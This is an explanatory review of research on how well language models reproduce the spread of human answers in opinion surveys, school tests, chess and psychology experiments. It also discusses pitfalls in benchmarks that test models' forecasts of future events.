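A model that stands in for a thousand people asked whether they trust vaccines has to reproduce the share who give each answer, since no single answer is correct for all of them. How well models do this depends heavily on how researchers obtain the answers. Models usually come closer to real opinion when they estimate the percentage who give each answer than when they answer as one respondent at a time, but some of that advantage comes from spreading the percentages almost evenly.

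### From a survey question to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take a survey question with fixed options and compute the share of real respondents who chose each one.
2. Write a prompt that asks the question and describes the group, for example "a typical respondent from Mongolia".
3. Obtain the model's distribution over the options, from the token probabilities of the option letters, from percentages that the model states, or from the sampled frequencies of many simulated respondents.
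4. Compute the distance between the two distributions.

When the options have an order, such as "very important" to "not at all important", many studies report

alignment score = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (number of options − 1)

An exact match scores 1.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) introduced "silicon samples", sets of simulated respondents that serve as cheap stand-ins for demographic groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from a large American opinion panel, and found that models' answers over-represented some groups and under-represented others.

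Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner objected in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) that the order of the answer options drives such results. If a model favours option A whatever it contains, reversing the options reverses the model's apparent opinion. How closely the model resembles any group then depends on where the survey lists that group's most common answer. The usual remedy, as in other multiple-choice tests, is to average the model's answers over several orders.

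### SimBench

Early studies used different questions and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) put 20 datasets into one multiple-choice format and tested 45 models. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions, each about a dataset's participants as a whole. Another has 6,343 cases that pair a question with a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

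The score compares the model's total variation distance from people's answers with that of an even split:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of model / distance of even split)

Suppose 60 percent of people choose A, 30 percent choose B and 10 percent choose C. An even split is 0.267 away from these proportions. A model that predicts 80, 15 and 5 percent is 0.20 away and scores 25. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a negative score means the model did worse than an even split.

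This formula is undefined when people's answers are evenly split, because the denominator is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance between an even split and people's answers over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.40, the prediction in the example scores 50 instead of 25, so scores are easiest to interpret as averages over many questions. A score of 100 is also unattainable in practice for some datasets, because the answers of small groups vary a lot by chance and two of these datasets allow groups of as few as ten people.

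The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its answers were about three-fifths as far from people's answers as an even split would be. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The newest models tested date from April 2025. Later models probably do better, because scores across eight models correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

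Scores generally rose by roughly equal amounts for each tenfold increase in model size. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.2 at 8 billion parameters, 16.6 at 70 billion and 28.4 at 405 billion, a gain of about 15 to 18 points per tenfold increase. But the tuned Gemma 3 models scored about the same at 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the base version of Llama 3.1 scored lower at 70 billion than at 8 billion.

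Reasoning before answering made little difference. Letting Claude reason for up to 4,000 tokens lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5, and asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. OpenAI's o4-mini gained about one point from a higher reasoning setting. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes the predicted answers more rational than people's actual answers, but they did not test this.

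Models did best on ordinary survey questions about attitudes and less well on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than an even split across the answer options on a questionnaire about Machiavellian traits, a set of conspiracy theories and the ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages models from expressing unpopular views, which is plausible for the first two but doesn't obviously explain the jokes.

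Naming a narrower group in the prompt lowered the scores of all five leading models tested, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. Scores fell 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.2 for men and women. Because Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, the losses on typical questions are probably smaller.

Religion was also the models' main weakness in *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026), which compared five models with surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models were generally close to public opinion on broad social issues but consistently misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Prompting in local languages and describing the group helped only partly. The researchers read token probabilities from models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the errors may be larger than if they had asked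 the same models for percentages.

### Does tuning help or hurt?

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are evenly split.

On questions with strong consensus, the tuned versions scored up to 40 points higher than the base models. This advantage shrank as disagreement rose and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and on the most divided questions the tuned versions scored lower. The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94, but this seems to be calculated from averages over groups of questions, so individual questions probably vary much more. An entropy of 0.8 is not unusual. The 60–30–10 split in the example has an entropy of 0.82, and a yes–no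 question that divides people 76–24 has an entropy of about 0.8.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to reward training, which concentrates probability on a few favoured responses, as in the reward-tilting formula given earlier. This would help when people agree and hurt when they don't. The researchers also estimate that tuning raised scores by 6.5 points through effects such as better instruction following, and lowered them by 1.7 points by reducing the entropy of the models' answers.

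The base models' success on divided questions may have a simpler explanation. As in the tests with requested distributions, their advantage may come largely from spreading probability widely, whatever they know about public opinion. The best of them scored only 15.9, not far above the score for an even split.

SimBench also takes token probabilities from base models but stated distributions from tuned ones, so its comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the method. Hu and colleagues chose stated distributions because token probabilities did much worse in every tuned model they checked, often scoring far below zero. The choice is sensible for measuring how well each model can simulate people, but it makes the gains from tuning hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 as a base model and 16.6 as a tuned one, and much of that gain could come from asking for percentages.

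The choice of method also weakens the explanation based on rewards. Reward training can make a model almost certain to write one particular reply, but that reply may itself spread the percentages across answers, as in "60, 30, 10". Concentrating probability on a few replies doesn't by itself make the percentages inside them more extreme.

The OLMo 2 family allows a slightly fairer comparison, because SimBench uses stated distributions for all the family's tuned stages. Preference training raised the score from −20.5 to 9.4 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 11.3 to 19.8 in the 32-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from −11.4 to −19.6 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Preference training, which causes the loss of variety according to the theory, therefore improved the stated distributions at two of the three sizes. To settle the question, researchers would have to use both methods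 on base and tuned models, probably with worked examples to help the base models write percentages.

### Different methods, different answers

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) shows that the choice of method can change the result within a single model. The study used the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, and three tuned open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. When the prompt asked for a particular country's opinion, the option with the highest token probability differed from the one with the highest stated share on 37 percent of questions.

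The stated distributions were closer to real opinion, with average alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for token probabilities. The top answers from the two methods were about equally close to the most common human answer, so the advantage came from the shape of the distribution. When the prompt named no country, average normalized entropy was 0.77 for human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated distributions, and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities. Changing the method alone therefore moved a tuned model's entropy by 0.3 to 0.7, so it is risky to attribute a difference in spread between SimBench's base and tuned models to their training.

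The right method depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher can use the stated percentages to predict a poll, but simulating a town meeting requires individual citizens who disagree in the right proportions. As with coin flips, a model that can state those proportions may still give every citizen the same opinion.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found this problem in American political polling. They took 84 questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 adults and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each of the 1,680 question-group pairs, they asked GPT-4o-mini to state the distribution of answers. They also asked it, 20 times per pair, to answer as one member of the group and justify its answer in writing.

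The stated distribution was closer to the survey in 77.3 percent of the pairings. The simulated individuals' answers varied far too little, and in many pairings all 20 chose the same option. The simulated answers were closer in some cases where nearly everyone in the real group agreed, because the stated distributions tended to be slightly too spread out. GPT-4o-mini was less accurate about conservative groups than about moderates.

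The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulated individuals, because with only 20 draws even a perfect simulator would miss the true share on an evenly divided yes–no question by about 9 percentage points on average. But chance can't explain so many unanimous groups. The study tested only one small model, which might have seen summaries of the survey results because the data appeared before its training cutoff.

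Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the stated distribution and the token probabilities. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the average kept the model's most probable answer on top 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated distribution. The average may describe the model better, since it takes account of what the model would answer. It predicts people slightly worse than the stated distribution alone, with a total variation distance from human answers of 0.338 compared with 0.288, and it doesn't make the simulated individuals any more varied.

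### High scores for flat answers

A nearly even distribution scores well against any population whose opinions are evenly divided. Liu and colleagues noticed this when they ranked countries by their alignment with OLMo 3.1 32B. The prompts named no country, so they compared the same stated answers with every country's survey results. Mongolia ranked second out of 66, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. The table compares the model's alignment scores with those of an even split.

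| Country | Even split | OLMo's stated answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.017 |

A model that knows nothing about Mongolia could therefore get most of Mongolia's score. The United States and Mongolia have almost the same alignment score, but the model improves on an even split nearly four times as much for the United States. A ranking of countries by raw alignment partly measures how divided each country is. SimBench reduces this problem by giving an even split an average score of zero.

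An even split is still a low standard, because people's answers to most questions have a typical shape. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter one in a study of instant noodle purchases. The data came from 52 Koreans in their twenties, who in 2010 imagined a weekly shopping trip under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift with one of three brands. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy noodles, which brand and how many packs. Nobody had published the data, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

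Moon and colleagues gave ten models the respondents' profiles and the promotions and had them answer as individuals. They compared the results with a baseline that ignores the promotion and always predicts the human answers pooled across all 12. On the number of packs, the baseline's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.64 packs, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a distance of 1.47. Every model did worse than the baseline, mainly because its answers were too similar to each other.

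Comparing average answers was a misleading way to judge which model was best. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the mean number of packs, with an average error of 0.73, but its distribution was 1.81 packs away from the human one. A model can match the mean by predicting that everyone buys five packs when half of real shoppers buy two and the other half buy eight.

Again, no model beat the pooled baseline at predicting whether people would buy noodles. About 95 percent of the human answers were "yes", and four of the models predicted a purchase every time. The models did much better on brand choice, where the best had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the baseline. But the prompts included each respondent's own brand preferences as percentages, which gave the models much of the answer.

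The pooled baseline is hard to beat because it uses the answers it has to predict, and the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly. A researcher with no survey data could not compute it. Still, the result shows that the models' adjustments for each promotion improved the match less than their loss of variety worsened it. Requiring structured reasoning before the answer made the match worse, raising average divergence across all three questions from 0.264 to 0.290.

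### Learning from real answers

A researcher who already has some survey data can use it to correct a model's predictions. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a regression that uses the share a model gives an option to predict the share of people who chose it. They then applied the regression to new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Across 15 models and three surveys, this improved alignment in 94.8 percent of settings, by 16.3 percentage points on average. Between one and ten example distributions could be enough. Describing the group in the prompt did not consistently improve alignment.

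Some of this gain may come from flattening the distributions. For the strongest model in each of five families, the correction raised average alignment to about 85 percent, from 64 percent for repeated single answers and 80 percent for stated distributions. A regression that gave no weight to the model's output would predict an even split across each question's options, and even splits already get high alignment scores.

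The usual fine-tuning method trains a model so that the probabilities it gives to the option letters match the shares of survey respondents who chose each option. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested this on three open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using part of the World Values Survey for training. It reduced the Wasserstein distance from the human answers by 13 to 30 percent on new questions, and by 10 to 44 percent when both the questions and the population were new.

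The improvement therefore also appears on new questions, though these came from the same survey and probably resembled the training questions in style. There is some evidence of broader transfer. On SimBench, Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on psychology experiments, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for its base model.

Huang and colleagues also tested a case that earlier work had neglected, in which a researcher already has a small sample of answers to the question being studied. Instead of fine-tuning a model, the researcher could simply report the sample's percentages. Across five surveys, these percentages had an average distance of 0.135 from the full survey results. Ordinary fine-tuning gave distances between 0.119 and 0.139, so it hardly improved on the sample and was slightly worse for one model.

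The paper's own method adds a second stage of training. Suppose the sample contains very few elderly rural women but many elderly urban women. The method estimates how answers differ between rural and urban people in other groups who are otherwise alike. It applies that difference to the answers of elderly urban women and trains the model to move its prediction for elderly rural women towards the result. This reduced the average distance to between 0.103 and 0.113, and would let a researcher reach the same accuracy with 53 to 69 percent fewer real responses. On new questions, the two stages together reduced the distance by 31 to 42 percent.

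The second stage assumes that each characteristic has the same effect whatever a person's other characteristics are. That assumption fails if, for example, rural life makes older people more conservative but leaves the young unchanged. Statisticians have long used regression models that pool information across groups in a similar way, but the study did not use one as a baseline. Its results therefore show that the method makes better use of a small sample than ordinary fine-tuning does, but not how much of the gain requires a language model.

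## Simulating people who make mistakes

School test questions and chess positions, unlike opinion surveys, usually have a correct answer, and a good prediction of what a struggling pupil or a weak player will choose often differs from it. This makes people's errors a good test of whether a model predicts people. On easy questions, the right answer is also the best guess at what someone will say, so a model that always answers correctly can look like a good predictor. On questions that most people get wrong, a good predictor has to favour a wrong answer, even if it would give the right one when asked directly. Tuned language models often fail this test because the people they simulate are too competent.

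### Measuring errors

A simulation can match a class's average score but get different questions wrong than the pupils do. In this invented example, each figure is the percentage of pupils who answer correctly.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Model A | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| Model B | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 87.5 |

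Model A's simulated pupils have exactly the right average success rate, but they do badly on the easy questions and well on the hard ones, so their success rates on individual questions are off by 40 percentage points on average. Model B ranks the questions perfectly by difficulty, so its correlation with the real success rates is 1, but its pupils make less than a third as many errors as real pupils. Researchers therefore need to compare the error rate on each question as well as the correlation.

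Evaluators need to check which wrong answers the simulated pupils give, as well as how often they give them. A pupil who treats the digits after a decimal point as whole numbers will say that 0.5 + 0.25 is 0.30. If the simulation answers 0.65 just as often, its error rate is right, but it makes a different kind of error and would mislead a teacher who used it to practise spotting misconceptions.

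Finally, simulated individuals should differ from each other as much as real people do. If half of a simulated class gets each of two questions right, the same half may get both right, or every pupil may get exactly one right. The success rate on each question is the same in both cases, but only in the first case are there strong and weak pupils.

### Hyper-accuracy

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had OpenAI models simulate participants in four classic experiments, identifying each participant only by a title and surname. The largest model they used reproduced the main human finding in three of the four. For example, 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed orders to the end of Milgram's electric shock experiment, compared with 26 of 40 people in the original. The models had almost certainly seen descriptions of these studies in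 training, so the researchers also wrote new material, including a different obedience scenario.

In the fourth experiment, simulated participants estimated quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. People's estimates vary widely, though their median is often close to the truth. With text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer to every question was exactly right and the middle half of the answers were identical, so at least half of the simulated participants gave the exact figure, which for aluminium is 660 degrees Celsius. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon. In the story, the child divides 238,900 miles by 60 and gets 3,982 hours.

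Earlier GPT models did not show the distortion, and Aher and colleagues suggest that tuning for truthfulness may have caused it. However, the later models were also more capable. An earlier model that can't give the melting point of aluminium will produce varied answers, which can look like a good simulation of varied people. Testing whether tuning is the cause would require comparing a base model with its tuned version, when both can give the right answer if asked directly.

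### Simulated pupils

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, tested simulated pupils on 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a US national assessment that publishes the share of pupils who answer each question correctly. They prompted ten open tuned models to answer as pupils at four skill levels, usually in classes of 300. The correlation between simulated and real success rates ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 for individual models. Averaging the three best models raised it to 0.75 for fourth-graders, 0.76 for eighth-graders and 0.82 for twelfth-graders.

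Asking the models to state the percentage of pupils who would succeed worked much worse, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. In opinion surveys, by contrast, stated percentages are usually closer to the truth than simulated individuals are. The difference may arise because a model can find where a test question is difficult by attempting it, while an opinion question has nothing to work through.

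The simulated pupils were poor at predicting which mistakes real pupils make. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only about 31 to 47 percent of questions. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two wrong answers chosen at random would match 33 percent of the time, and the worst models may have done no better than that. Acquaye and colleagues put chance at 25 percent and describe the results as modestly above it. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) criticises some earlier methods for implicitly assuming that pupils differ in how often they make mistakes but not in the kinds of mistakes they make.

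Acquaye and colleagues also conclude that models that are weaker at mathematics tend to simulate pupils better. Gemma 2 27B, which answers 74 percent of the questions correctly, reached a correlation of 0.78 for twelfth-graders, while Qwen2.5 32B, which answers 93 percent correctly, reached only 0.51. A model that rarely errs may make too few errors to spread them across questions as pupils do. But the pattern could also reflect differences between model families. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B have similar accuracy, at 81 and 83 percent, but Llama's correlations were 0.42 to 0.44 and Gemma's were above 0.70. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) also points out that a very weak model may make errors that have little to do with what real candidates find difficult.

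Pupils also respond to teaching, and Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated ones do so realistically. They gave a model a problem and a pupil's wrong answer, told it to play the pupil, and supplied one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. Their score is

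selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

where each F is the share of cases in which the pupil switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned or generic feedback. A pupil who changes only when the teacher has found the real problem scores 1, and one who changes whatever the teacher says scores 0.

On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer in 91 percent of cases after targeted feedback, 89 percent after misaligned feedback and 73 percent after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. Qwen3 4B switched in 92 to 94 percent of cases, whichever type of feedback it received. Do and colleagues conclude that the models treat any correction as a cue to drop the role and solve the problem. Fine-tuning on examples of selective responses raised the score by up to 0.56.

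The score compares models with an ideal pupil. A real pupil who hears only "that's not correct" may check the sum and fix it, especially after a careless slip. The prompts also gave the wrong answer without naming the misconception, so the model had to infer what the pupil believed. Still, misaligned feedback worked almost as well as targeted feedback in the Llama model, which is hard to reconcile with a pupil with a stable misunderstanding.

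### Weak chess players

Chess offers cleaner tests because players have numerical ratings and a chess engine can measure how bad each move is. The most common measure is how often a model's top prediction is the move a person actually played. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, report these figures for fast online games, with all ratings pooled:

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Allie, trained on human games | 56% |
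| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a tuned language model | 55% |
| Maia-2, trained on human games | 52% |
| ChessGPT-base, a language model trained on chess | 43% |
| Leela Chess Zero, built to win | 41% |

Leela's low score shows that strong moves are a poor predictor of the moves people play. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct scored close to the specialised models, although it received only the moves so far and a header with the players' ratings and the time control. The model differs from ChessGPT-base in too many ways for the comparison to show the effect of tuning, but it could clearly still predict human moves after tuning.

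A model can predict the most likely move in each position without making realistic errors. If most weak players find the best move in a position, a model that always predicts that move will score well but never blunder there. To detect this, evaluators need to examine the model's whole distribution over moves or count the blunders in games it plays.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies the internal activations of Maia-2 when it imitates a weak player. Maia-2 is a transformer trained only on chess that takes the players' ratings as input. The researchers collected more than a million positions where the model blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the activations. Average accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly changed with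 the rating, so the model represents a threat about as clearly even when it predicts that the player will miss it.

Retraining only the last layer of Maia-2, about 8 percent of its parameters, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating group from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. The retraining used the best moves as targets, so it may have added chess knowledge that the original model lacked. But amplifying activations associated with the relevant concepts, without retraining, also raised the share, to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for random changes. Jiao and colleagues selected positions where the rating changes the move, so these figures don't describe ordinary games. They show that a network can contain the information needed for a good move and still predict the bad one, as a faithful simulation of a weak player requires.

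### Centaur as a synthetic participant

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to human behaviour in general. They converted data from 160 psychology experiments into text and used it to train Centaur, the fine-tuned Llama model that also appears in SimBench, to predict participants' choices. Centaur predicts these choices well for much of the data, and they proposed using it to try out experiments before recruiting people.

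Using a model as a synthetic participant requires more than predicting a person's next choice. Suppose a person chooses option A 50 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then chooses option B 50 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same rule generates its own sequence starting with A, it picks A forever. The rule predicts well because each prediction is based on the person's real last choice, which a synthetic participant doesn't have.

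Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on three tasks, both predicting recorded choices and making its own. In the first task, one of two options paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than the tuned Llama model of the same size. But when it made its own choices, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted. The recorded choices in this task came from a simple learning model rather than people, so the task provides weaker evidence about human behaviour than the other two.

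In the second task, which was in Centaur's training data, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur again predicted individual choices well, but its own choices did not show this effect. The third task, which was not in the training data, showed that a simulation can fail by being less competent than people, not only by being more competent. In this card-sorting test, the sorting rule changes without warning, and Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

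The failures resemble the drift in long generated texts. Binz gave Namazova and colleagues feedback on using and evaluating Centaur, so they are less likely to have made a simple mistake in running it. The results undermine the proposal to use Centaur in place of participants, but they don't refute the claim that it predicts choices well.

### Why simulated people are too competent

Tuning could plausibly cause this problem, since developers reward models for correct and helpful answers. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox" in which a capable model's habits of reasoning and helpfulness override an instruction to act as a learner who knows only part of the material. Reasoning before answering also brought little or no benefit on SimBench. But the tests of simulated pupils by Acquaye and colleagues and by Do and colleagues used only tuned models, so they can't show that tuning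 causes the problem. Do and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that what a model is trained to do matters more than whether it has been tuned.

Vague prompts probably explain some of the difficulty in simulating pupils. "A student at the Basic level" does not say what the student misunderstands, so the model has no basis for choosing one wrong answer over another. Even small additions can help. In classes of 50 simulated by Gemma 2 9B, giving pupils varied first names raised the correlation with real success rates from 0.57–0.67 to 0.66–0.74. Acquaye and colleagues don't know why, but stereotypes attached to the names may contribute. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports better simulations of 1,052 Americans using much fuller descriptions. A vague prompt doesn't justify hyper-accuracy, though, because a randomly chosen adult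 is unlikely to know the melting point of aluminium.

A model may also be too competent because its training data contains too few mistakes by the kind of person it has to predict. Reference works print the melting point of aluminium, but hardly anyone publishes a wrong guess at it. The chess models support this explanation. Maia-2 learned from a vast number of real blunders, each labelled with the player's rating, and it reproduces them. Siu and Istead's model, which adds written instructions to a strong chess network, drifts back towards stronger play at ratings far below those in its training data, and they attribute this to the strong network underneath.

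### Labels that describe the situation

Collecting more real behaviour and labelling it by type of person can introduce new errors through the labels. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) studies the simulated users that developers use to test chatbots. Developers often take logs of real conversations, have a model read each one to the end and label it, and then train a simulator to produce the user's messages given the label. If a user became angry because the old chatbot gave bad answers, the label "frustrated user" reflects those answers as much as the person. A simulator trained on that label will produce angry messages even when a new chatbot answers perfectly.

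A shop assistant that recommends one of two items illustrates the problem. Users buy the first item 80 percent of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20 percent of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations are labeled "purchase". If a new assistant always recommends the first item, 80 percent of real users will buy it. A simulator that draws its labels in the old proportions still produces purchases half the time, so the test does not detect the improvement.

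In real chatbot logs, users averaged 4.31 turns per conversation, while a simulator trained on summaries of whole conversations averaged 7.37. In a test with shoe shoppers, a simulator trained on such summaries expressed negative sentiment 26.8 percent of the time with an unfamiliar, very terse assistant, compared with 11.9 percent for real shoppers.

Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend labels that were true before the conversation began, or a description of the user's state that the simulator updates at each turn from what has happened so far. They also suggest telling the simulator what kind of assistant it faces. Doing this while also updating the state at each turn reduced negative sentiment with the terse assistant to 12.2 percent. In the chatbot logs, updating the state at each turn reduced the average conversation length to 4.78 turns, but the simulator still wrote highly detailed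 requests 21.1 percent of the time, against 11.5 percent for real users, and refined its requests step by step much less often.

The same problem could affect simulated pupils. If a researcher labels pupils "struggling" after reading whole tutoring sessions, some of them will have struggled because the tutor explained badly. A simulator trained on that label would produce pupils who keep struggling even with a better tutor.

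## Probabilities for events after the training cutoff

Training data can teach a model to imitate pupils or chess players, but it doesn't contain the outcomes of later events, such as elections, so the model can't have memorised them. The reference distribution for forecasts of these events is what happens in the world, rather than what people write or answer. Each event happens only once, so researchers have to pool many forecasts to check calibration. In recent tests, the best language models forecast somewhat better than simple baselines but worse than prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

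### How a forecasting test works

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use questions such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff on 8 February 2026. A test built from such questions has five steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline and a resolution rule, which states what counts as "yes" and how to decide it.
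2. Choose a forecast date that falls after the model's training data ends and before the outcome is known.
3. Give the model the question alone, or add news from before the forecast date, or let it search for such news.
4. Have the model state a probability.
5. Score the probability once the event has resolved, usually with the Brier score or log loss.

The safest tests use questions that are still open when the model answers, as the benchmark ForecastBench does. But the results can take months, so many researchers run backtests instead. They ask the model to answer questions that have already resolved as if it were an earlier date.

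### How answers leak into a backtest

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a backtest can reveal the answers to its questions. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no", because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026. A question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 can only be in a 2024 dataset if the war has already happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset and 10 percent in another have this flaw.

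Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can hint at their own answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which few people would think to ask beforehand. On a dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers reached over 80 percent accuracy by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

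Search tools can leak later information even when researchers restrict them by date. Paleka and colleagues found a page with a claimed date of January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. When they searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results included an article on the Electoral College, which became relevant to that date only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. The article was old, but its ranking apparently reflected later events. Filtering out misdated pages doesn't fix this, and an older or simpler search engine may find much less useful evidence.

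A model's official cutoff date is also unreliable. OpenAI listed October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, but the model gave the exact date of a 15 November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when a prompt stated its cutoff as November. Paleka and colleagues note that this could have been a lucky guess, since the press had already discussed a possible meeting that month. They recommend using the model's release date as the limit, or leaving a gap of a few months after the official cutoff.

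Finally, a model may copy human forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets, and market prices can appear in the training data or in search results. A model that repeats the market price will match the market's accuracy without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving models the past prices and measuring how much the models' forecasts improve on them. They acknowledge having no proof that any of these flaws inflated published results.

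### How the choice of questions affects scores

Forecasting questions often depend on the same event, which can reward overconfident guesses. For example, a test might have 100 questions written before the 2024 American election, where every answer will be "yes" if one party wins and "no" if the other does. A forecaster who thinks the election is even and answers 50 percent throughout has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives one party a 100 percent chance and answers accordingly scores either 0 or 1, for a worse average of 0.5. But if ten models each pick a party at random and answer with the same certainty, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one of them scores 0 and ranks first. Testing models over several separate periods makes such luck less likely to last.

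Linked questions can distort calibration too. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the rest. The second forecast is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099), but it is less well calibrated, because 20 percent of the front-runners won when the forecast gave each of them 10 percent. At most one of the five could win, so the share who won had to be either 0 or 20 percent, and both are 10 points away from the forecast.

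Base rates affect the Brier score in a less obvious way. If an event has a probability b, a forecaster who always gives b has an expected score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for an even question but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5 percent chance, so there is much less to gain on rare events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 questions of each kind:

| Forecaster | Even questions | Rare events | Average |
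|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Predicts every rare event perfectly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Predicts even questions somewhat better | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The third forecaster wins easily, although foreseeing every rare event is arguably the greater achievement. The second and third forecasters are closer under log loss. If the third forecaster's 0.15 comes from calibrated forecasts of about 82 and 18 percent, its average log loss is 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the second.

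Question sets can also be narrow in topic. ForecastBench reports that 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Paleka and colleagues found that questions from sources like this one, unlike those from prediction markets, follow only a few templates. A high score on such a set may be weak evidence of how well a model forecasts elections or scientific discoveries.

### Forecasts without search

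Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six tuned models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. They compared the models with a baseline that gives every question the overall share of "yes" outcomes. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, the baseline had a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models did slightly better, at 0.183 to 0.192. Qwen2.5 32B, at 0.210, was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, and Qwen2.5 7B did worse than the baseline, at 0.234. The baseline had a small unfair advantage because Li and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes of the same questions.

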